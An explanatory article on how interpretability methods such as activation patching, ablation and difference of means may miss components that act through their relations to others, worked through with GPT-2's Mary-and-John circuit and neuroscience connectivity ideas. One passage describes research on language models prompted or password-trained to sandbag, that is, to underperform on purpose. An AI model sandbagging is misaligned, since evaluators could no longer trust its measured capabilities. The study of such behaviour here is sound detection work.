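# Do Interpretability Methods Miss Components That Act Through Their Relations to Other Components?

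## Components, activations and the standard ways to locate a function

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Much of the work is localisation, in which researchers pick something the network can do, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts responsible. A *component* is a part that researchers can measure or alter separately, and its *activation* is the number or vector it outputs on a given input. The usual methods compare activations between two kinds of input, or overwrite some activations and observe the output. A standing concern is that these methods overlook components whose own activations barely change but which alter how other components affect one another.

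GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, provides a simple example of the worry. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". Attention head 4.11, one component of the model, copies information about each word to the position of the next word, so its output at "went" carries information about the preceding "John". GPT-2 works from left to right, and nothing it computes at "went" can depend on a later word, so the head's output there is the same in both prompts.

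Removing that output still hurts performance on the task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) isolated the heads that perform this task and measured how far the score of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one. This lead averaged about 3.10 with head 4.11 in place at that position and 1.75 without it. These figures are for the isolated heads, not the whole model. Comparing the two prompts gives the head a score of zero, but removing it at that position reduces the lead by a little under half. Explaining this difference requires knowing how the model is built and what each method computes.

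### The transformer, as far as it matters here

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. That vector starts off the *residual stream* at its position, a running total to which every layer adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. If $x_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, the layer does two things in turn:

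$$z_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_i h_\ell^i(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = z_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(z_\ell).$$

The attention heads $h_\ell^i$ first add their outputs to the stream, then the multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds its own. Both rescale the stream before using it. This step is called layer normalisation, and the formula includes it in the functions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

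Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. At each position $i$ a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then matches the query against the keys of the current and all earlier positions and adds up their values accordingly:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j,$$

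where $d_h$ is the length of the query vector and softmax turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. Queries and keys determine where the head looks (the field says it "attends" to a position). Values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it carries from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable, and Wang and colleagues tested them separately on a few heads that supply the name in the Mary and John sentences. These heads put on average 0.59 of their attention on the right name. For the other half of the job the researchers skipped attention altogether: they passed the stream at a name token straight through the value and output matrices, as if the head had looked at nothing else. The same name then ranked among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, against less than 20 percent for an average head.

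An earlier component can change a head's output in two ways. It can change what information the head carries by changing the values, or change which word the head attends to by changing the queries or keys.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *HydraHead* that most newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. This doesn't change the formula for a single head.

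The MLP processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's values and applies a nonlinear function that maps most negative inputs to nearly zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats heads and neurons alike because both add vectors to the stream.

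After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$. The result is one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a choice between two names the usual readout is the logit difference,

$$y = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}),$$

which is positive when the model favours Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other readouts, mainly because components add to logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The difference also ignores whatever raises both names equally, such as a component that merely detects that some name should come next.

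### The indirect object identification task

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the indirect object identification task. The first clause introduces two people, the second names one of them again as the subject, and the model has to supply the other. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7 percent accuracy for its own run of the task, so the success rate evidently depends on the prompts and the scoring method.

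A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven groups. They called the 26 heads a *circuit*, a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for a behaviour. In the table, the number before the point is the layer and the number after it is the head, both counted from zero. The S in "S-Inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

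| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and write down where the first one stands |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", by way of the Previous Token record, and also signal the repetition |
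| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend as Name Movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply the name if the Name Movers are out of action |

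With every head outside the circuit fixed at an average value, the 26 heads kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference, or 3.10. The account still has gaps. The study that found the circuit tested for them by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing how the two behaved. They behaved alike when the removed heads were a whole group or a random selection, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole effect.

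Researchers still favour it as a test case. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls it the nearest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, largely because people worked it out by hand and removed heads in groups as well as singly. Later researchers can therefore check automatic scores against it.

### Comparing averages

Let $a_c(x)$ be the activation of component $c$ on input $x$. The cheapest score needs only two sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$, say prompts on which the model succeeds and prompts on which it fails:

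$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \in A}[a_c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in B}[a_c(x)].$$

This is the *difference of means*. If the activation is a vector, the length of the difference can serve as the score. The method doesn't alter the model, and the formula doesn't include the output $y$, so the score depends only on the size of the average change. A neuron whose average activation differs greatly between the two conditions gets a high score even if nothing later in the network uses it.

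### Swapping activations

*Activation patching* brings the output in. It needs a clean prompt $x$, on which the model gives the answer of interest, and a corrupted prompt $x'$ that differs in some chosen respect. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the other, overwrites a single component's activation with the saved one and lets everything after it recompute. Write $y(x;\, a_c \leftarrow v)$ for the output on $x$ when the researcher has set component $c$ to the value $v$. The swap can go in either direction:

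$$\text{noising:}\quad N_c = y(x) - y\big(x;\, a_c \leftarrow a_c(x')\big),$$

$$\text{denoising:}\quad D_c = y\big(x';\, a_c \leftarrow a_c(x)\big) - y(x').$$

In noising, researchers put a corrupted activation into a clean run to see what breaks, and in denoising they put a clean activation into a corrupted run to see what is restored. Heimersheim and Nanda treat a large noising effect as evidence that the activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, and a large denoising effect as evidence that it was sufficient to restore it. They warn that neither implies the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for ranking components.

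Raw effects are hard to compare across prompts, so researchers often rescale them. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), for instance, divides the denoising effect by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted output:

$$\frac{y_{\text{patched}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean output. The logit difference can mislead in denoising. The corrupted model usually gives the wrong name a much higher score than the right one, so a patch that simply damages the model can lower the wrong name's score and look like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the individual names as well.

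Patching measures how swapping an activation between two prompts affects the output, so the result depends on what the prompts have in common. Suppose the corrupted prompt changes only the second name, as in the case at the start. Head 4.11 then has the same activation at "went" in both runs, so the swap changes nothing and both scores are zero, whatever the head does for the model. If all the names are replaced with three unrelated ones, as Wang and colleagues did for many of their experiments, the head's activation differs between the runs and the swap can affect the output. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend trying a range of corrupted prompts and keeping track of which properties each one changes.

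Patching is also slow, since every component needs its own run. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once with a first-order (straight-line) approximation. Write $\delta_c = a_c(x) - a_c(x')$ for the change in activation. Expanding the output around the clean run gives

$$N_c \approx \delta_c \cdot \nabla_{a_c}\, y(x),$$

the change in activation times the gradient, where the gradient is the rate at which the output responds to a small nudge of that activation. One run on each prompt and one backward pass supply the numbers for every component. For denoising one takes the gradient at $x'$ instead.

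The estimate's accuracy depends on how much the gradient changes between the two activations. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show, as a step in a proof, that the true noising effect equals $\delta_c$ times the *average* gradient along the straight line from the corrupted activation to the clean one, with the rest of the model left in its clean state. Attribution patching replaces this average with the gradient at one end of the line. This works well when the change is small or the output responds evenly along the line, but the estimate can be badly off if the response flattens out or reverses partway. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used exact patching in their experiments because they wanted to study the effects themselves rather than the error of an approximation.

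### Removing a component

*Ablation* does without the second prompt. The researcher overwrites the activation with a fixed value $b$ and records the loss:

$$R_c = y(x) - y(x;\, a_c \leftarrow b).$$

Zero ablation sets $b = 0$. Zero is an arbitrary value for a component whose output is never near it, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual output as if it were constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and switched to mean ablation, where $b$ is the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.

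So the choice of reference set matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, because one name always appears twice in the original sentences, and averaging over those would have preserved the repetition that the circuit detects. They also averaged within each template to preserve the grammar of each position. Ablation can detect head 4.11 when a swap between the two opening prompts cannot, because ablation replaces the head's record of "John" with an average over many names.

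An ablation score measures the effect of removing a component, so it includes everything the component does for the output on that prompt, even what it does identically in both of the conditions that patching compares. Ablation is therefore broader and less specific than patching. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching for most purposes, partly for that reason and partly because ablation tends to push the model further from its normal states.

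### Reading a component's direct contribution

The last measurement uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If $o_c(x)$ is the vector that component $c$ adds to the stream at the final position, then

$$L_c = \big(W_U[\text{Mary}] - W_U[\text{John}]\big) \cdot o_c(x)$$

is its *direct logit attribution*, where $W_U[\cdot]$ stands for the unembedding vector of a token. Treat the final layer normalisation as a fixed rescaling, and these contributions, together with that of the original token vector, add up to the logit difference (apart from constant terms). The method needs a single run and no intervention. Tan and colleagues plotted per-head contributions of this kind for a long-text retrieval task and found that only a few heads in a layer contribute much. They went on to build a cheaper model by keeping full attention only for the heads that their interpretability analysis marked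 as critical for retrieval, so a head's score can decide what becomes of it.

$L_c$ covers only a component's direct effect on the logits through the residual stream. It leaves out any effect the component has by changing the input of a later one.

For a neuron in the last MLP layer at the final position, all these scores differ only in whether they measure the effect of the change in activation between prompts or the neuron's entire contribution on the clean prompt. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference (ignoring the final normalisation). Noising, denoising and attribution patching measure the effect of the change, so they all give (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.0. Zero ablation and direct logit attribution measure the entire contribution, so they both give 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

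That works because no later component uses what the neuron writes and the neuron's effect is a constant multiple of its activation. Head 4.11 at "went" meets neither condition. Nothing at that position feeds directly into the prediction, so the head's direct logit attribution there is zero, and its record of "John" can affect the answer only through the heads that read it.

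## What it means for a component to act through its relations

Head 4.11's importance at "went" therefore depends on its connections to later heads. Researchers use similar language for several different situations. Two components' activations may vary together. One component may influence another more on some inputs than on others. Two components' joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. A component may work by comparing two vectors, as an attention head does with queries and keys. Training may also change the weights that connect components. A method can detect one of these and miss the others, so each needs its own definition.

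### Correlated activity and influence

Neuroscientists call correlated activity *functional connectivity* and the influence of one system on another *effective connectivity*. Both terms come from electrode recordings of several nerve cells at once (McIntosh, 2010), and brain-imaging researchers later adopted them. In *Functional connectivity*, a brain-scan study of people doing a verbal fluency task, Friston, Frith and colleagues (1993) defined functional connectivity as the correlation over time between measurements from different brain areas. In *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) widened this to any statistical dependence between two systems, and stressed that the term implies nothing about what caused the dependence. Effective connectivity always has a direction, and estimating it from brain recordings requires an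 explicit model of the causes.

For components $i$ and $j$ of a neural network, the two definitions become

$$F_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}_{x}\big(a_i(x),\, a_j(x)\big), \qquad E_{i \to j}(x) = \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{x}.$$

$F_{ij}$ is a correlation across a set of inputs and is the same in both directions. $E_{i \to j}(x)$ is the rate at which component $j$ changes in response to a small change in component $i$ on the single input $x$. Researchers can measure the total influence by letting everything between the two components recompute, or the direct influence by holding it fixed.

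Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues use functional connectivity to study language models that underperform on purpose (*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, 2026). They measure how strongly pairs of attention heads vary together across 400 test questions, whereas neuroscientists usually measure correlations across time.

Correlation doesn't imply influence, because two components that read the same earlier component will correlate even if neither affects the other. Chains also produce extra correlations. If one brain region drives a second and the second drives a third, all three become correlated. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* illustrates how a few strong connections can produce a dense table of correlations this way. For example, if each link in a linear chain produces a correlation of 0.8, the two ends correlate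 at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with no direct connection between them.

Influence doesn't imply correlation either. Suppose a component's activation is $c = ga$, where $g$ and $a$ are independent and each is +1 or −1 equally often. Increasing $a$ slightly always changes $c$ by the same amount, raising it when $g$ is +1 and lowering it when $g$ is −1. These two cases cancel across many inputs, so the correlation between $a$ and $c$ is zero.

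The distinction matters in practice in brain research. Friston (2009), in *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, discusses an experiment on rats with a form of epilepsy, in which electrodes showed where the seizures began. Functional MRI records blood flow, which lags behind nerve activity by several seconds, and the blood-flow response varied greatly between brain areas. A method that looks for statistical dependence over time gave sensible results only when applied to estimates of the underlying nerve activity. A model of influence that allowed for the blood-flow response correctly placed the source in the somatosensory cortex.

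Interpretability researchers don't have this measurement problem, since they can read every activation exactly and compute the derivatives. But a correlation between two heads still doesn't show that they are directly connected, because both may depend on a common source, or one may affect the other through a chain of other components.

### When influence depends on the input

Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues (2019), in *A tutorial on group effective connectivity analysis, part 1*, explain how neuroscientists model influence that changes with the task. Their method, dynamic causal modelling, represents the activity of several brain regions as a vector $z$ and its rate of change as

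$$\dot z = Jz + Cu, \qquad J = J_0 + \sum_k u_k M^{(k)}.$$

(The letters here differ slightly from theirs.) Entry $J_{mn}$ is the strength of the connection from region $n$ to region $m$, and it's a derivative, as in the definition above. The inputs $u_k$ stand for experimental conditions, such as showing words or showing pictures. A condition can drive a region directly, through $C$, or change the strength of a connection, through $M^{(k)}$. If a condition adds 0.3 to a connection with a baseline strength of 0.2, the connection's strength is 0.5 while the condition lasts and 0.2 otherwise. *Dynamic causal modelling* (2003), an early account of the method, focused on these changes in connection strength.

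In this basic version, the experimenter's conditions change the connections. In a later extension, activity in one region can change the connection between two others. Such a region is a *gate*, a component whose activation changes how strongly other components affect one another or the output. Gates are the main reason for the worry about standard methods, because a gate can matter a great deal while contributing little to the output directly.

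Neuroscience has a similar problem. According to Zeidman and colleagues, researchers studying a task usually choose which regions to include in a connectivity model by first testing each location separately for a change in activity. They then use the model to explain how those changes came about. This procedure would tend to leave out of the model any region whose average activity stayed the same, even if its connections had changed.

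### Interaction, matching and training

Two components *interact* if changing both has a different effect from the sum of changing each one alone. For example, $a$ and $b$ interact if raising either one alone adds 1 to the output but raising both adds 5. Experimenters also look for interactions between conditions. In the language study that Zeidman and colleagues use as their example, the hypothesis was that words would produce a stronger response than pictures specifically when people were judging meaning.

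Interaction and input-dependent influence overlap but are not the same. If $b$ changes how strongly $a$ affects the output, then $a$ and $b$ interact. However, a component's influence can also vary with its own activation. If the output is $a^2$, the influence of $a$ is $2a$, which varies across inputs even though no other component is involved. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that a component's interactions with the rest of the model contribute to its noising score, so interactions matter even to researchers who only want to rank components.

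Attention heads contain an interaction by design, since the product $q \cdot k$ depends on both the query and the key. Suppose a head with two-dimensional vectors has the keys (2, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 2) for "John". With the query (2, 0), the products are 4 and 0, and after scaling and softmax the head puts about 94 percent of its attention on "Mary". With the query (0, 2), it puts about 94 percent on "John". Changing only the query's direction makes the head carry information about a different word.

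This kind of *matching* is relational in a narrower sense than the others, since it's a specific operation inside one head on a single input. It happens even if the head matches the same pair of vectors on every prompt, so that its connections don't change between conditions. Matching also makes it easy for other components to act as gates. A component that writes to the query can change which word's information reaches the output without altering that information. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the S-Inhibition heads do roughly this to the Name Movers.

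The remaining sense concerns the weights. Neuroscientists distinguish both functional and effective connectivity from *structural* connectivity, the physical wiring of the brain. The nearest equivalent in a trained network is its weights, which change with further training. Brains also change with experience. Friston (1993) estimated effective connectivity over 12 consecutive scans during a verbal fluency task and found that its changes fitted a Hebbian model, in which connections strengthen between areas that are active together.

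A language model's internal organisation can likewise develop while its architecture stays the same. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured the extent to which pairs of attention heads carried information jointly in snapshots of Pythia-1B, a small open model, saved at successive stages of training. In the finished model, pairs in the middle layers did this most. This pattern was absent in the earliest snapshots and emerged gradually.

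To study wiring altered by training, researchers have to compare two sets of weights, whereas the other senses apply within a single model. It's easy to mix these up. Niyigaba and colleagues work with some models that are prompted to underperform and others that developers have trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. Training changed the wiring of the password models. But if a researcher runs one of these models with and without the password, the weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in its connections must come from the input.

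### Cases that only look relational

A component may have a small activation and a large effect. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.01 and its outgoing weight adds 1,000 to a logit per unit of activation. The neuron then adds 10 to the logit, which is a lot. Its activation is small only because of the choice of units, since multiplying the activation by 1,000 and dividing the outgoing weight by 1,000 would leave the model's outputs unchanged. The neuron's contribution doesn't depend on what any other component is doing. A ranking by raw activation would miss this neuron, but patching would find it as long as its activation differed between the two prompts.

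A function may also be spread over many components. If 100 neurons each add 0.03 to a logit difference of 3, every individual score will look negligible, and a researcher who studies only the ten highest-scoring components will miss most of the function. But removing all 100 neurons lowers the logit difference by exactly 3, so the researcher can account for the whole function by adding up the small scores. When components interact, their individual scores don't add up to their combined effect, and the researcher has to test them in combination.

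Finally, a component may *represent* a relation. A neuron could be active whenever a prompt contains a pair of antonyms such as "hot" and "cold". The relation is between the words, and a difference of means can detect the change in the neuron's activation. Similarly, the output of the Duplicate Token heads in the Mary and John circuit depends on whether a name has occurred before. Representing a relation is easy to confuse with acting through one because a network usually needs some form of matching to detect a relation. The component that represents the result may then be easy to find even if the components whose outputs it compares are not.

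### An example with two units

The smallest case in which a comparison of averages fails has two units, $a$ and $b$. Each is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. They read the input separately, so overwriting one leaves the other unchanged. Their values are always equal in condition A and always opposite in condition B, and the output is their product.

| Condition | $a$ | $b$ | Output $ab$ |
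|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Both $a$ and $b$ have an average of 0 and a magnitude that is always 1. Each unit taken separately has exactly the same distribution in A as in B, so no statistic of one unit's activation can distinguish the conditions. But the correlation between the units changes from +1 to −1, and so does the output. Anyone who sees both units can identify the condition, so the information is *synergistic*, meaning that it is available only from the two together.

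Measuring influence doesn't necessarily help. The derivative of the output with respect to $a$ is $b$, which is +1 half the time and −1 half the time in both conditions, so its average is 0 in each. A researcher who measured effective connectivity on every input and then averaged within each condition would again find no difference. Neither $a$ nor $b$ influences the other in either condition, so the effective connectivity between them stays the same even though their functional connectivity reverses.

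Activation patching does detect the units, but their scores depend on how the researcher pairs the runs. If the researcher takes a run in condition A, where the output is +1, and replaces $a$ with its value from an unrelated run in condition B, the new value equals the old one half the time and the output stays at +1. The other half of the time, it has the opposite sign and the output becomes −1. The output therefore averages 0, a drop of 1 out of the total change of 2. Swapping $b$ gives the same result, so each unit is scored as accounting for half of the change, even though every individual swap changes the output by either 0 or 2.

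Researchers usually prefer matched prompts that differ in only one respect. Suppose the two runs share $a = +1$ and differ only in $b$. Patching $a$ now has an effect of 0, since it replaces +1 with +1, and patching $b$ has an effect of 2. Only $b$ appears to affect the output, whereas only $a$ would appear to if the runs shared $b$ instead. The output depends on both units in the same way, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the choice of prompt pairs.

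Even a direct test for interaction can fail. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that a component's measured interaction is zero if the change of input leaves either the component or the rest of the model unaffected. Any run from condition A differs from any run from condition B in exactly one unit, so the measure gives zero for every such pair, even though the output is a pure product. Pairing two runs from the *same* condition, such as (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), can expose the interaction. Swapping either unit alone then changes the output by 2, while swapping both changes it by 0.

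Ablation detects both units in this example. Setting either one to zero, its average value, makes the output 0 and raises the loss by 1 in condition A. Setting both to zero also raises the loss by 1, so the separate effects don't sum to the joint effect.

A network needs very little machinery to compute this product. Let $r(t)$ be $t$ when $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise, a common choice for a neuron's nonlinear function. For these inputs

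$$ab = r(a+b) + r(-a-b) - 1,$$

so two neurons and a constant are enough. In condition A one of the neurons outputs 2 and the other 0, depending on the sign of $a$, and each averages 1. In condition B both are always 0. A difference of means therefore finds these two neurons immediately, and gives no hint that $a$ and $b$ are involved.

Perfect cancellation like this is artificial, and the example can't show how often anything close to it occurs in trained models. It does show that comparing averages can completely miss components that the output depends on entirely. It also raises the question of whether something in the network always reveals the change, as the two neurons did here.

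### Why some activation has to change

There is a simple argument that something always does. It's reasoning from definitions, with no experiment behind it:

1. A trained model uses the same weights on every input.
2. The influence of one component on another, on a given input, is a derivative evaluated at that input.
3. With the weights fixed, this derivative can differ between two inputs only if some activation differs.

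It follows that no connection changes between two inputs unless some activation changes as well.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which we can check against the parts of a transformer. A neuron that computes $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ responds to its input at the rate $\sigma'(w \cdot x)\,w$, which depends on how strongly the input already activates it. With the attention pattern fixed, an attention head passes information from position $j$ to position $i$ at the rate $A_{ij} W_O W_V$, where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Layer normalisation divides the stream by a scale $s$, so a larger $s$ weakens the influence of everything the stream carries. Many newer models also have gated MLPs, which multiply two numbers, and the product responds to each number at a rate equal to the other. When an influence runs through several steps, these rates are multiplied and added. Every term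 in the formulas is either a fixed parameter or a quantity that the model computes from the input.

Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on "Mary" in one prompt and 0.1 in another. Even if the information at "Mary" is identical in both prompts, it directly influences the head's output six times as strongly in the first.

The first premise fails when training changes the weights. Take a component $b = wa + c$ and an input on which $a = 1$. With $w = 1$ and $c = 1$, $b$ is 2. If further training changes the weights to $w = 2$ and $c = 0$, $b$ is still 2. The influence of $a$ on $b$ has doubled, but no activation on this input has changed. The argument therefore doesn't apply to comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their blocks of weights, are less of a problem. The weights in use vary between inputs,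 but a router selects them using scores that are also activations.

The argument also holds for large changes, although the second premise uses derivatives, which describe only small ones. This matters because a neuron that is switched off has a derivative of zero but may still respond to a large change. The result of overwriting a component with any chosen value depends only on the weights, that value and the other activations on the input, so it can't differ between inputs if all of those are the same.

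In the basic version of dynamic causal modelling, the brain-modelling method described earlier, an experimental condition can change a connection without acting through any region in the model. In a language model, by contrast, any difference between two conditions has to enter through the tokens and then act through activations.

So the strongest version of the worry, in which only the connections change, is impossible within one model. But the argument only guarantees that something else changes somewhere on some input, and a researcher who compares averages could still miss that change. For example, averaging can erase it, as with $a$ and $b$ above, whose values differ from run to run but have the same mean in both conditions.

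A component's activation may change only slightly and still have a large effect on another component. Suppose a gate has the value $g = 1/(1 + e^{-100u})$, where $u$ is the activation of an earlier component. If $u$ rises from −0.05 to 0.05, the gate goes from nearly closed (0.007) to nearly open (0.993). Ranking components by the size of the change in their activations would place $u$ near the bottom. This is mainly a problem if the researcher records $u$ but not $g$, since the change in $g$ is obvious.

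The change may also be spread across many components. Suppose 100 components jointly set a head's query, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, and each one's average shifts by 0.1 between conditions. With 400 prompts per condition, each shift is about 1.4 times its standard error, which is hard to tell from noise. The sum of all 100 shifts by 10, about 14 times its standard error. Testing the components one at a time would therefore find little of a change that is easy to detect in the query.

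Sometimes researchers don't record the relevant quantity. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues record only the length of each head's output vector at each generated token, so their record would stay the same if the vector changed direction but not length. Niyigaba and colleagues keep the whole vector, but only at the last token before the answer. Both choices suit the networks these researchers wanted to build, but neither record includes the attention weights.

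Neuroscientists often can't record what they need and have to infer it. Friston and colleagues' 2013 review describes a study of anaesthesia in which a model with an unobserved source in the thalamus explained the data better than models limited to the measured cortical areas. When a language model's weights are available, researchers can always record the missing quantity, but it is hard to know that it matters.

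The most serious objection is that the component whose activation changed may not be the one whose role changed. The logit difference is a sum of direct contributions, so if its average differs between two conditions, at least one component's average contribution must differ too. Comparing the average contributions will therefore find at least one component. But it may find only components near the end of the computation, like the two neurons that compute $ab$, and miss the components that supplied their inputs.

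Head 4.11 shows how this can happen in a real model. Its record at "went" is the same in both of the opening prompts. In Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit, the Induction heads attend to that record when the second name is "John". When the second name is "Mary", they should instead attend to the matching record of "Mary", at the word "and". The record at "went" then becomes largely irrelevant because of a query that a different head computes four words later, at the second name.

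## Comparing average activations between two conditions

Researchers compare average activations between two conditions either to change a model's behaviour, by adding the difference to its activations, or to rank components by how much their activations differ. Sometimes a dozen or so prompts are enough. Both uses miss a component like head 4.11 at "went", whose output doesn't differ between the conditions.

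### Contrastive activation addition

Rimsky and colleagues introduced *contrastive activation addition* in 2023. Turner and colleagues had shown earlier that year that adding the difference between two activations to a running model could change what it wrote. The newer method averages over many examples. A researcher collects prompts that show some property and prompts that don't, such as cheerful and gloomy texts, and records the residual stream $h$ at one layer. The difference between the two averages is a *steering vector* $s$, which the researcher adds to the stream while the model generates text:

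$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha s.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Researchers usually check whether the output shows more of the property and still reads well. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, ran this check on three models with eight or nine billion parameters, using other language models as judges. On expressing a basic emotion, Gemma 2 9B scored 23.2 out of 100 without steering, 78.9 with a contrastive vector, and 76.7 when the prompt asked for the emotion. The vector did worse on AxBench, a benchmark of more varied concepts with scores from 0 to 2, where it scored 0.48, compared with 0.17 without steering and 1.03 with prompting.

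So a difference of averages often contains something that the model responds to. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied how steering vectors produce this response for one behaviour (refusing requests) in three models. A vector can change how much attention a head gives each token (its attention weights) and the information the head carries from those tokens (its values). When they steered the model but held every attention weight at its unsteered level, the success rate of steering fell by only 8.83 percentage points on average. It fell by 64 points when they held the values fixed instead, which shows that the vectors worked mostly through the values.

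It would be easy to read this as evidence that behaviour seldom depends on where heads look, but some of the result may come from the way the vector enters the model. The researchers added the same vector at every position, which shifts every key by the same amount $\Delta k$ and the query by $\Delta q$. The match between the query and the key at position $j$ becomes

$$(q + \Delta q)\cdot(k_j + \Delta k) = q \cdot k_j + \Delta q \cdot k_j + (q + \Delta q)\cdot \Delta k.$$

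The last term is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax, and the shift in the keys doesn't change where the head attends. (This ignores layer normalisation and the position information that these models build into queries and keys.) An ordinary change of prompt alters some positions but not others, so it can redirect attention in ways that adding the same vector at every position can't. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their findings may be specific to the one behaviour they studied.

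### The functional localizer

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity while a person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of non-words. They call this comparison a *functional localizer*, and AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted it to language models in 2024. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) used it to look for units that respond to grammar in seven models. A unit here is one dimension of the residual stream after one layer.

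Their materials cover 67 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each. One sentence in a pair is grammatical and the other is a slightly altered, ungrammatical version. The researchers recorded each unit's activation at the last token and took its absolute value, $m = |a|$. They then computed Welch's $t$-statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

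$$t = \frac{\bar m_A - \bar m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}.$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of $m$ in a condition and $n$ is the number of sentences. They kept the 1 percent of units with the highest $t$.

The selection was very repeatable. When the researchers split the sentences for a phenomenon into halves and ran the localizer on each, the two sets of units overlapped by 63 to 95 percent, depending on the phenomenon. To test whether the units mattered, they set them to zero and ran the model on sentences they hadn't used for the selection. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for an equal number of random units. The loss varied widely between models, from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek. The phenomena with the most repeatable units didn't show larger losses, so a localizer can select the same units consistently even if they aren't especially important.

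Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results with more complicated abilities in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which tested 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images. They looked for units for reasoning about other people's beliefs by comparing ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, and for mathematics units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. Removing the top 1 percent of units did no significantly greater damage than removing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. The mathematics units also mattered more for the belief tasks than the belief units did.

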